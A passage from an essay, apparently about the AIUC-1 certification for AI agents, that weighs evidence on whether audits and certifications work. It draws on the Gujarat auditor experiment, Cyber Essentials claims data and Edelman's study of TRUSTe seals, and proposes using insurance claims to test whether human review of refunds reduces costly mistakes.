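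Older fields have more evidence, but it is mixed. In the Gujarat experiment, factories with the more independent auditors cut their pollution, so better auditing changed what the factories did as well as what the auditors reported. The British government reports that organisations with the controls from Cyber Essentials, its information security certification scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference may be due to other precautions, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls.

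Certification can also attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. He attributed this to the issuer checking applicants too loosely, which made the seal most attractive to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. AIUC-1 involves much more testing than those seals did, but the same danger would arise if suppliers could choose a narrow scope and a lenient auditor.

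AIUC and its insurers could produce better evidence than anyone else because they will see the insurance claims. C007 is optional, so they could compare certified suppliers that have human review with those that don't, matching agents that do similar work and handle similar sums. If suppliers with reviewers had no fewer claims per million refunds, buyers would have reason to doubt that the reviewers were preventing costly mistakes.
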